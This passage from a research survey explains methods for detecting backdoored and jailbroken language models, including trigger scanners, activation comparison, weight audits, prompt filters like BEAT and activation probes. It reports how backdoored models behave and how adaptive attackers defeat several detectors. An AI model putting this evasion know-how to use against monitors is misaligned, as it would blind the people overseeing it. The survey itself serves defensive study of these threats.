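Third, it cuts these fragments into candidate triggers, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss:

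loss = average over prompts of (*a* × attention from the prompt to the candidate + *b* × uncertainty about the answer + *c* × log-likelihood of the model's usual answer)

Attention measures how strongly a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The researchers found that the model draws little on a trigger when it processes the rest of the prompt, and that a trigger makes the model more certain of its answer and its usual answer unlikely. All three effects lower the loss, so a low loss is suspicious. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for one hidden behaviour, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the other.

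In the last step, the scanner tries the ten candidates with the lowest loss and flags the model if any of them clearly changes its behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. Most had learned to respond with the same hostile sentence whenever a prompt contained the trigger. Six had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

| Hidden behaviour | Model | Number of weights | Detected |
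|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 of 1 |
| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 of 1 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 3 of 3 |
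| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 41 of the 47 models (87%), with no clear trend by model size. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

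The scanner missed five models with a fixed reply. In two of them, the trigger was not in the list of fragments. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the hostile reply above the trigger. Those pieces didn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models, but a person reading the list would probably have become suspicious.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though some models were much less sensitive to partial triggers than others. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate shared almost no text with the trigger but worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could elicit harmful answers.

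These results may not carry over to jailbreak backdoors. The scanner ranks its candidates using the model's answers to harmless prompts, and both hidden behaviours in the study change those answers. A jailbreak backdoor's trigger hardly changes them, so the ranking would probably need harmful test questions, and the last step would have to check whether the model stops refusing. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that testers could design other measures for the last step, but tried only the two that fit their own backdoors. They also focused on fixed phrases, and a trigger that varies with the context would leave no single fragment to find.

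### Comparing the suspect with a copy that never learned the secret

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (September 2026) describe a method that doesn't depend on memorised text in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They fine-tune a clean public model, preferably from the same family as the suspect model, until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 everyday prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one.

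The tester then gives both models new prompts and measures how far apart their activations are just before they answer:

gap = sum over layers of the distance between the suspect's activations and the copy's

A second version of the score, which compares only the directions of the activations, often separated the prompts more sharply. A large gap means that the suspect model is doing something the copy never learned.

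One of the test models replied with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on various subjects. The group about Harry Potter in general scored highest, about six standard deviations above the average, although its prompts did not set off the backdoor. High scores thus extend to prompts that resemble the trigger, so a tester can find a clue without knowing what to look for.

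The study covered eight backdoored models, three of them with jailbreak backdoors. Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* were the trigger for one jailbreak backdoor. For that model, a group of jailbreak attempts in archaic language scored 6.4 standard deviations above the average, again without setting off the backdoor. The other two jailbreak backdoors had meaningless strings as triggers, which no ordinary prompt resembles. For those models, requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and the like scored highest instead.

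That last result is weaker evidence that someone had changed how the models handle harmful requests. The clean model in that comparison was related to the suspect models but trained separately, and two such models can refuse different requests even if neither has a backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues also scored each full ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour all came first. The rankings for the eight backdoored models scored 0.40 to 0.85, and random rankings averaged 0.16 to 0.31. When the prompts contained the actual trigger, the gap was 7 to 205 standard deviations above normal, but a real tester wouldn't have those prompts.

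The method produces a ranked list that a person must interpret. Even in a clean model, some group ranks first and about 26 of the 518 groups fall in the top 5%. The researchers didn't report how often a reviewer would find clean models suspicious, so the method's false positive rate is unknown. They had also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and the rankings became much worse when the copy came from a different model family.

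In a preliminary test, adaptive attackers could lower the Harry Potter group's rank from 1st to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% to 48% of prompts with the trigger.

### One relevant output in 512

Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether the Harry Potter model would reveal its planted behaviour from memory by letting it generate 512 short texts freely. Only one was related to the behaviour, a question about the title of the fourth book. A scanner that looks for recurring fragments would have found almost no evidence of the behaviour in these texts.

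The comparison isn't quite a fair test of the Microsoft scanner, because Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting instead of 510. Also, about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger condition, compared with half for the fixed-reply models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained. A model that has seen the trigger more often is more likely to repeat it. Still, the experiment shows that a backdoor can work without leaking readily.

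The two methods could be used together. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the 512 texts by the gap, the one about Harry Potter came second, and the first and third were meaningless texts made up of numbers. Free generation can therefore supply candidates even when a tester doesn't know what to ask about, and the tester can then use the gap to pick out the few that matter.

### Newer audits

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) recovered triggers without running the suspect model. Khilar subtracts a reference model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. These scores alone are little help in finding the trigger, because the same tokens tend to rank high in every fine-tuned version of a model, and the rankings in two clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar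 therefore compares each token's score with its scores in at least five clean versions and picks the token that stands out most.

The top token picked out by Khilar's weight-based method was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. In one of the models, the method searched 49,152 tokens. These backdoors made the models agree with users' wrong suggestions rather than answer harmful requests, and nobody knows whether the method works on large models. Khilar cites research on another kind of weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion. An adaptive attacker defeated Khilar's method completely without weakening the backdoor.

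Another approach makes the model being tested describe what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They then trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, that makes such a copy report its own behaviour when asked. The adapter also works on copies with behaviours that were not in its training data.

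Shenoy and colleagues tried the adapter on nine models that complied with harmful requests only when they were written in a secret code, like two of the attacks in the auditing-agent study. Without access to the training data, the adapter's five most likely descriptions included the correct one in 57.8% of runs. The adapter described the models as no longer refusing, but its descriptions never included the code. A tester would learn that something was wrong but would still have to find out how to trigger the behaviour.

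The adapter also helped auditing agents on *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they have learned not to admit. Agents with the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of cases, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Every model in the collection has a hidden behaviour, so this result doesn't measure false alarms. *AuditBench* also reports that tools that work well alone often fail to help an agent, much as Egler and colleagues found.

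An attacker who knows about the adapter can largely defeat it. *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on seven of the published models cut the adapter's detection rate from 100% to between 0% and 20%, without noticeably changing the models' answers.

The trigger can be hard to find even when testers know the hidden behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to a trigger with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Testers who suspect a jailbreak backdoor are in a similar position, since they know that it makes the model answer harmful requests but not what triggers it.

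### What each method needs and can miss

| Method | What the tester needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing agent (Egler and colleagues) | Training data, and the model before and after fine-tuning | Attacks whose data gives no visible hint |
| Memory scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The suspect's files | Triggers that the model doesn't repeat, or that vary with the context |
| Matched copy (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The suspect's weights, a clean related model, everyday prompts and time to fine-tune | Meaningless strings that no ordinary prompt resembles |
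| Reading the weights (Khilar) | The suspect's weights, a reference model and at least five clean fine-tuned versions | Backdoors by adaptive attackers, and perhaps those in large models |
| Introspection adapter (Shenoy and colleagues) | The suspect's weights and an adapter trained for its base model | The trigger itself, and models altered to defeat the adapter |

A company that offers fine-tuning can use all five methods, and should start with the data. A platform can use the last four if it has a suitable clean model or adapter. A company that sees only a third party's text can use none of them as described.

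Some triggers don't occur in a conversation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists triggers that depend on what a web page or tool returns, on which tools and permissions an agent has, or on what has built up over several turns. A model that passes every test in a chat window may therefore behave differently once a company connects it to email and files, so testers need to examine the model inside the system that will run it.

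## Can an attack be recognised from the incoming prompt?

A company that uses a third party's model can't inspect its weights or training data, but it sees every prompt before the model answers. It can examine the prompt's wording or test whether the prompt weakens the model's refusals. Examining the wording can reveal a string of gibberish but rarely a short, ordinary-looking trigger. Testing for weakened refusals exposed nearly every trigger in the original experiments, but far fewer when the harmless prompts were as varied as real traffic.

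### Likelihood filters

A likelihood filter uses a small language model to measure how predictable a prompt is, and flags prompts that are too unlikely. The usual score is perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text.

Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens and the filter's model gives each one a probability of 0.1, so the perplexity is 10. Adding five tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 0.0001, raises it to about 40. Adding three ordinary words, each with a probability of 0.05, raises it only to about 11. A filter with a threshold of 20 would flag the gibberish and pass the ordinary words, because perplexity measures how unusual the text is, not what the user is requesting.

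The ONION filter looks for single words that don't belong in a prompt. It removes the words one at a time and measures how much the perplexity falls each time. The largest fall is the prompt's suspicion score. Yi and colleagues tested ONION on triggered prompts for five models whose backdoors came from corrupted human feedback. The table combines their results with Zhong and Raghunathan's list of the models' triggers. The two right-hand columns show ONION's detection rate at a 5% false positive rate on two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

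| What the trigger looks like | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters, digits and symbols | 100% | 96% |
| A made-up name containing a digit | 97% | 91% |
| A plant's Latin name | 70% | 31% |
| An English sentence about apple juice, without spaces | 36% | 15% |
| An English sentence about global warming, without spaces | 9% | 5% |

ONION detected fewer triggers the more they resembled English, and even the two sentences are slightly odd because they lack spaces. In another experiment, with a single short word as the trigger, ONION detected 4% of the triggered prompts from AdvBench and none from MaliciousInstruct. A lower threshold would catch more triggers, but it would also flag more harmless prompts containing code, rare names or misspellings.

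### Guard classifiers

A guard classifier is a separate model trained on labelled examples to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It classifies prompts by what the user is asking for, so it can catch a fluent harmful request that a likelihood filter would pass. It also helps against backdoors, because a trigger affects only the model that learned it. Adding the trigger to a plainly worded request for a weapon doesn't make the request look any less harmful to the guard.

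For the same reason, the guard can't detect the trigger. It gives a harmful request nearly the same score with or without the trigger that makes the model answer it, so the company can't tell from the guard's alarms that its model has a backdoor. If the request is borderline, or hidden in a secret code like those in Egler and colleagues' audits, the guard may not flag it at all. Stricter settings flag more harmless text, which was already a problem for the moderation model in those audits.

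### Voting over altered copies

Some jailbreak prompts depend on a long string that stops working if a few characters change. A defence called SmoothLLM exploits this by making several copies of each prompt, changing some characters in each copy at random, and sending them all to the model. If most copies get a refusal, the system refuses the original request.

Suppose each character has a 5% chance of being changed, and any change breaks the attack. A 100-character attack string stays intact in 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of copies, so the vote almost always goes against it. A four-letter trigger stays intact in 0.95^4, or about 81%, of copies. With five copies, the trigger has a 95% chance of staying intact in at least three, in which case the vote favours answering.

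Yi and colleagues tested two related methods that compare answers instead of counting votes. One deletes each word of the prompt in turn and records the largest change in the meaning of the answer. If the deleted word is the trigger, the answer changes from compliance to refusal. The other translates the prompt into German and back, which may destroy the trigger, and compares the answers to the original and back-translated prompts.

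Both methods can raise false alarms, because deleting or rewording an important part of a harmless question changes its answer too. The deletion method also assumes the trigger is a single word, and the translation method assumes the trigger doesn't survive rewording. At a false positive rate of 5%, deletion detected an average of 20% to 37% of triggered prompts and translation detected 31% to 76%, depending on the group of backdoors and the prompt set.

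### How BEAT tests a prompt

In June 2025, Yi and colleagues published a detector called BEAT that looks for the trigger's effect on refusals. Jailbroken answers vary with each request, but refusals are much alike, so a sudden lack of refusals is easier to recognise than any particular harmful answer. BEAT adds a harmful test question to each incoming prompt and checks whether the model still refuses it. The method has five steps:

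1. The defender asks the model several harmful test questions, ten times each, and chooses the one with the most consistent answers.
2. The defender stores the first ten tokens of each answer to that question.
3. When a user's prompt arrives, the defender joins it to the end of the test question and samples the first ten tokens of ten new answers.
4. A small language model turns each opening into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
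5. The defender measures how far the new openings have moved from the stored ones, and flags the prompt if the distance is above a threshold.

The model should still refuse if the user's prompt contains no trigger, even if the user's own request is harmful, but with the trigger present, the backdoor should make it answer the test question as well. In principle, BEAT can therefore also detect a trigger in a harmless prompt, where the trigger would otherwise have little visible effect. However, all the triggered prompts that Yi and colleagues tested were harmful.

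The added question has to be harmful. Yi and colleagues also tried adding a harmless question about flying a kite to users' prompts and measuring the change in the first word of the answer. The scores of prompts with and without the trigger overlapped heavily.

BEAT measures the shift with the earth mover's distance. One can picture the stored openings as piles of earth and the new openings as holes of the same total size. The distance is the least work needed to fill the holes:

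earth mover's distance = smallest possible sum of (share of openings moved × distance moved)

Suppose the model refuses the test question 10 times in 10 when asked it alone. Suppose also that all refusals are identical, all compliant openings are identical, and the distance between the two kinds is 0.8. With a harmless prompt attached, the model refuses 9 times in 10. One opening in ten now differs from a refusal by 0.8, so the score is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. With a triggered prompt attached, the model refuses 1 time in 10, and the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Any threshold between 0.08 and 0.72 separates the two prompts. Real refusals differ slightly in wording, so most harmless prompts get a small positive score even if the model refuses every time.

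The example also shows why the defender needs a question that the model reliably refuses. If it refused only 2 times in 10 when asked the question alone, a trigger could move at most 0.2 of the openings, for a score of 0.16. Yi and colleagues choose the question by its consistency:

consistency = 1 − average distance between all pairs of answers to the question

Ten identical refusals have a consistency of 1. Five refusals and five compliant answers would have a consistency of 0.6 in the simplified example, because half of the 100 ordered pairs are 0.8 apart. But a model that always complies in the same words would also have a consistency of 1, so the defender should read the answers before relying on the question. If the model answers every candidate question, as an abliterated model might, BEAT has no refused question to use, but the defender has already found that the model doesn't refuse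 when it should.

### The original results

Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on backdoors planted through fine-tuning in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and on the five models trained with corrupted human feedback. Each test used 100 harmful prompts with the trigger, 100 without it and 100 harmless prompts. BEAT's average AUROC was above 0.996, and it detected every triggered prompt at a false positive rate of 5%. It did equally well on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

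A grammatical pattern used as a trigger was harder to detect, since joining two prompts can disturb the pattern. BEAT's AUROC fell to 0.937 with one test question, but averaging the scores from three questions raised it to 0.965. ONION, deletion and translation had AUROCs between 0.446 and 0.758 on the same trigger.

The defender has to set the threshold without examples of the trigger. Yi and colleagues did this by scoring 100 harmless prompts and choosing the value that 95% of them fell below. On new harmless prompts, the false positive rate was 5% for Llama and 7% to 8% for Mistral, while BEAT detected 99% to 100% of the triggered prompts. At 5%, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would flag 50,000 of them.

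### Tests on more varied traffic

Zhong and Raghunathan ran BEAT on the same five models trained on corrupted human feedback, to compare it with their own detector, WeightWatch, which reads activations. They replaced the 100 harmless prompts with a much larger mixture. About two thirds came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. The rest came from UltraChat, a set of machine-written conversations that was also the source of the original 100. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that BEAT detected in each study.

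| What the trigger looks like | Original test, 5% false positives | Varied traffic, 2% false positives | Varied traffic, 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 100% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Made-up name | 100% | 32.0% | 97.8% |
| Latin name | 100% | 1.9% | 63.6% |
| Apple juice sentence | 100% | 2.9% | 26.8% |
| Global warming sentence | 100% | 8.0% | 43.5% |

Both studies used the same models and triggers, so the drop most likely comes from the change in harmless prompts, although Zhong and Raghunathan also used a different set of harmful prompts. In the data, they found ordinary instructions that affect BEAT in the same way as a trigger. One asked the model to summarise the theme of "the passage above". When this instruction is joined to a harmful test question, the model summarises the question harmlessly instead of refusing it. BEAT checks only the opening words of the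 reply and counts the missing refusal as a sign of a trigger.

Using several test questions probably wouldn't solve this problem, because a request to summarise the text above could lead the model to summarise any of them instead of refusing. Reading the full answer might distinguish a harmless summary from real compliance, but none of these studies tested that as a second step. The traffic also contained some jailbreak attempts by real users. BEAT's alarms on those count as false positives in this test, although an operator might want to see them, so the published rates somewhat understate its practical value.

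Zhong and Raghunathan also planted backdoors in nine models of their own and saved each model at five points during training. The backdoors started working about halfway through, so only the last three checkpoints of each model are a fair test. At a false positive rate of 2%, BEAT detected nothing on 20 of these 27 checkpoints and at most 21.2% of triggered prompts on the others. At 10%, it detected between 23% and 100% of triggered prompts on the nine final checkpoints, with a median of 91%. This suggests that BEAT responds to most of the triggers, but that somewhere between 2% and 10% of harmless prompts score just as high.

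Narrower tests have given better results. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.94 on merged models with an active backdoor. The test used only harmful prompts, half of which contained the trigger. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026), BEAT detected 93% and 97% of triggered prompts on two models, at a false positive rate of 5%, when the backdoor changed the answer from its first word. Detection fell to between 47% and 76% when BEAT read 32 or more tokens instead of ten.

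### Models with weak or unusual refusals

In May 2026, Li and colleagues tested BEAT on five smaller models with jailbreak backdoors, using 50 prompts with the trigger and 50 without it for each model. Three were base models and two were instruct models, which are base models trained further to act as assistants. The last column of the table shows how often each model answered harmful prompts that did not contain the trigger. Those figures come from an earlier experiment in the same survey with the same type of backdoor.

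| Model | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false positives | Harmful prompts answered without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, base | 0.39 | 2% | 78% |
| Llama 3B, base | 0.04 | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 3B, instruct | 0.74 | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen 4B, base | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 4B, instruct | 0.49 | 0% | 0% |

BEAT performed clearly better than guessing only on the Llama instruct model, and even there it detected just one of the 50 triggered prompts at a 5% false positive rate. An AUROC of 0.04 is far below chance and means that triggered prompts nearly always scored lower than clean ones, so BEAT would mostly flag clean prompts.

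Li and colleagues attribute the failures to weak safety training. They say clean prompts moved the base models' answers further from the stored ones than triggered prompts did. Weak refusals convincingly explain the result for Llama 1B, which answered most harmful prompts even without a trigger and so had few refusals for one to remove. They don't fully explain the result for the Qwen base model, which refused every harmful prompt without the trigger in the earlier experiment. Clean prompts may have displaced its refusals in much the same way as the summary request that Zhong and Raghunathan found.

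BEAT may have failed on the Qwen instruct model for a different reason. The model's trigger worked on 56% of harmful prompts in the earlier experiment, but on only 4% and 8% in two others in the survey. If the backdoor was that weak when Li and colleagues tested BEAT, the trigger would rarely have changed the model's answers, leaving BEAT little to detect.

BEAT's results can differ widely even on a model from the original study. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two older backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B and found detection rates of 22% and 32% on AdvBench, but 0% and 3% on MaliciousInstruct, at a false positive rate of 5%. In two other models with older backdoors, the rates were 98% and 100% on AdvBench but 0% and 5% on MaliciousInstruct. A detection rate for BEAT is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model, the backdoor, and the harmful and harmless prompts used.

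### The cost of checking each prompt

BEAT runs the model again for every incoming prompt. With ten openings of ten tokens each, it generates 100 extra tokens per request, and the model also reads the user's prompt a second time. The answers to the test question without the user's prompt require no extra generation per request, because the defender stores them in advance.

On Llama 3.1 8B, generating the ten openings together took 0.67 seconds, compared with 2.78 seconds one after another. The whole check took about 0.9 seconds per prompt. A simpler version that compares only the first word of each answer took about 0.4 seconds, with an average AUROC of 0.991 instead of 0.999. The deletion method is slower for all but the shortest prompts because it runs the model once per word.

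These times come from a model that the researchers ran themselves. A company that buys access to a model over the internet may have to pay for the extra text, and it has to send the joined prompt ten times if the supplier doesn't offer several answers per request. The company can hide some of the delay by running the check while the model writes its normal answer and showing the answer only if the prompt passes.

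### Why the test question must stay secret

BEAT fails if the attacker knows the test question when planting the backdoor. In an experiment where the attacker did, its AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. Yi and colleagues consider this case unrealistic because there are endless harmful questions to choose from. They suggest keeping the question secret and changing it at random.

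Keeping the test question secret is harder in the setting BEAT is designed for, where the attacker also supplies the model over the internet. The supplier could find the question in its own logs, so a company that used the same one for months would reveal it with every check. Changing questions takes little work, since each new one needs only ten stored openings and a threshold based on harmless prompts.

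Secrecy doesn't protect against every adaptive attacker. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues designed a backdoor that only slightly changes the beginning of the model's answers, and BEAT detected none of its triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 5%. Reading more of each answer doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues increased the length from 10 to 20 tokens, BEAT still missed the backdoor and began to flag up to 17% of the same prompts on an untampered model, where the trigger has no planted effect.

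### Ordinary jailbreak prompts

BEAT may also detect jailbreaks that don't involve a backdoor. Text that makes a model answer many different harmful requests should also weaken the model's refusal of the test question. Yi and colleagues call such text a natural trigger.

BEAT was tested on Vicuna 7B, an older open-weight chat model, using jailbreak prompts that had worked on it. For attacks that add the same text to every harmful request, the AUROC was 0.970 and BEAT detected 85% of the prompts. For attacks that put examples of harmful questions and answers before the request, the AUROC was 0.988 and BEAT detected 96%. Both results are lower than those for planted triggers, but still good.

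BEAT was less effective when the attacker had fitted the added text to one particular request, with an AUROC of 0.910 and 55% of the prompts detected. Such text is less likely to work on an unrelated test question, so the model often still refuses to answer it.

These results cover a single model with weaker safety training than current models, and the harmless prompts were less varied than those that later caused many false alarms. The researchers also prepared the attacks without access to the detector. They note that attackers who can interact with the protected system while developing their prompts may get past BEAT, and they left that case for later work.

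## Can activations reveal an attack while the model answers?

An operator that runs its own model can read the model's activations as well as the prompts and answers. The activations can show that the content is harmful, that the prompt resembles a jailbreak, or that a planted behaviour has switched on. Detectors of harmful content are the most developed. Google uses one to protect Gemini, and Anthropic has tested one on a month of real traffic. Planted behaviour is harder to detect because the operator usually has no example of the trigger, though a trusted reference model can compensate for the missing example.

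### Three different signals

| Signal | What the detector looks for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Activations typical of dangerous requests or answers | A trigger in a harmless prompt, and harmful prompts that a trigger makes look harmless |
| Attack form | Activations typical of jailbreak prompts | A plainly worded request to an abliterated model |
| Planted behaviour | Unusual activity along directions that fine-tuning added | Jailbreak prompts that work on an untampered model |

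A trigger can hide harmful content from a detector by changing how the model represents the prompt. In July 2026, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* compared a backdoored Llama 2 7B's activations on harmless prompts, harmful prompts, and harmful prompts with the trigger. In the first layer, the activations on harmful prompts were much the same with or without the trigger. By layers 11 and 21, the three groups had separated, and the triggered prompts had moved towards the harmless ones. At layer 31, near the end of the network, the triggered prompts were more similar to harmless prompts than to untriggered harmful prompts.

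A detector that separates harmful from harmless prompts could therefore miss a triggered prompt, especially if it reads the last layers. But the triggered prompts still formed a separate group in the middle layers, so a detector built to recognize that group could catch them. The evidence is limited to plots for one model, with at most 100 prompts per group, so it shows how a detector could fail but not how often it would.

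### Scoring harmful content token by token

An activation probe for harmful content turns the activations at each token into a probability. The simplest version multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The *a*'s are the activations, and training sets the *w*'s and *b*. A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 means about 88%. Calculating the score adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed the activations. For a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the score takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

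Cunningham and colleagues trained an activation probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A single odd token can get a high score by chance, and one false alarm is enough to block an answer. During training, they therefore averaged the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

smoothed score at token *t* = (score at *t* + score at *t* − 1 + … + score at *t* − 15) / 16

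Suppose one token scores 6 and the 15 before it score −3. That token alone would give a probability of harm above 99%, but the smoothed score is −2.4, which gives about 8%. If all 16 tokens score 2, the smoothed score is also 2 and the probability stays at 88%. Once the system is running, it uses a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

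Another difficulty is that each training conversation has a single label, even if the harmful part starts halfway through, so ordinary training would push the activation probe to flag innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues weighted each token in proportion to e^(smoothed score). A token with a smoothed score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3, so the innocent opening of a harmful conversation hardly affects training. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation carries a heavy penalty. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the attack success rate, and using both worked best.

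The test used about 7,000 exchanges written by attackers whose work was not in the training data. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the attack success rate was about 1.4%. The activation probe beat a small separate classifier and almost matched a larger one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

### Adding a separate classifier

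The activation probe and the Haiku classifier tend to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores let fewer attacks through than using either alone. The final system runs the probe on every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the classifier. It then uses a weighted average of the two scores to determine whether to block the answer. The table compares this system with three that don't use activations. A serious failure is an attack that got harmful answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

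| System | Serious failures | Queries by hired attackers | Cost relative to the oldest system | Real requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier for prompts and one for answers alone | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then an exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

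Serious failures fell from 0.019 to 0.009 per 1,000 queries when one exchange classifier replaced the two separate classifiers, but there were too few failures to prove that the exchange classifier is better. If the two systems were equally strong and failures were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models. The stronger argument for exchange classifiers is that some answers only make sense alongside the prompt. An activation probe has the same advantage, because the activations at each token of an answer also depend on the prompt.

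The low flag rate is better supported. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025. The activation probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those requests may have been real attacks, so the false positive rate could be even lower. By comparison, BEAT's developers accepted a false positive rate of 5%. But Cunningham and colleagues' system checks only for help with a few types of weapon, so it would not flag a jailbroken model that gave advice on fraud.

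### Long prompts can hide a harmful request

Google's version reads only the prompt and looks for requests to help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues found that activation probes trained on short prompts could fail almost completely on long ones. Their long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly harmless code, with a harmful request placed before, after or within it.

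Averaging the score over the whole prompt causes this failure. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 5 each, and the other 899,950 tokens score −2. The average is still almost exactly −2. Kramár and colleagues instead score every window of ten consecutive tokens and keep the highest result:

prompt score = highest weighted average in any ten-token window

In the example, a window inside the harmful request scores 5 no matter how much code surrounds the request. Each average uses learned weights, so tokens that matter more for the decision count more. The table compares this design with plain averaging, learned weights over the whole prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt as text.

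| Error | Plain average | Learned weights, whole prompt | Highest window | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
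| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |

Taking the highest score can cause false alarms on long prompts, because they have many scores and one may be high by chance. One variant that used the highest scores of single tokens caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. Training directly on long prompts also solved the problem, but took 22 times the training resources.

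The chosen activation probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain, the combined error was lower than for either detector alone, though the error bars were wide. They say their methods don't much reduce adaptive attackers' success. Both they and Cunningham's team worked with untampered models, so neither study shows whether a trigger could hide a harmful request from these detectors.

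### Recognising the form of an attack

Other detectors look for signs that the prompt is a jailbreak, whatever the user is asking for. In February 2026, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained one in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* using a method called tensor decomposition. For one layer, the activations for many prompts form a three-dimensional block of numbers, arranged by prompt, token position and activation. The method approximates this block as a sum of 20 patterns:

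activation ≈ sum over the 20 patterns of (strength in this prompt × strength at this position × strength in this activation)

A 100-token prompt produces 409,600 numbers at each layer of a model with 4,096 activations per token. After the decomposition, the detector represents that prompt with 20 numbers, each measuring how strongly one pattern is present. A small classifier then learns which combinations are typical of jailbreaks.

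Kadali and Papalexakis tried this on eight models and could separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts from the early layers onwards. The models included an abliterated Llama and several base models with no safety training, so the separation can't depend on a working refusal mechanism. The classifier probably responds to the form of the prompt. The method is therefore useful on models that no longer refuse, but a detected prompt isn't necessarily a successful attack.

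The two researchers published the detection results only as charts. Their most precise figures come from an experiment in blocking attacks, in which the abliterated Llama skipped layers where the classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts usable. A jailbreak counted as stopped if the answer was garbled, and a detected jailbreak could still work, so these figures don't give the detection rate or the false positive rate. The test prompts came from a collection that also supplied jailbreaks for the training data, and the experiments didn't include attacks produced by automated optimisation.

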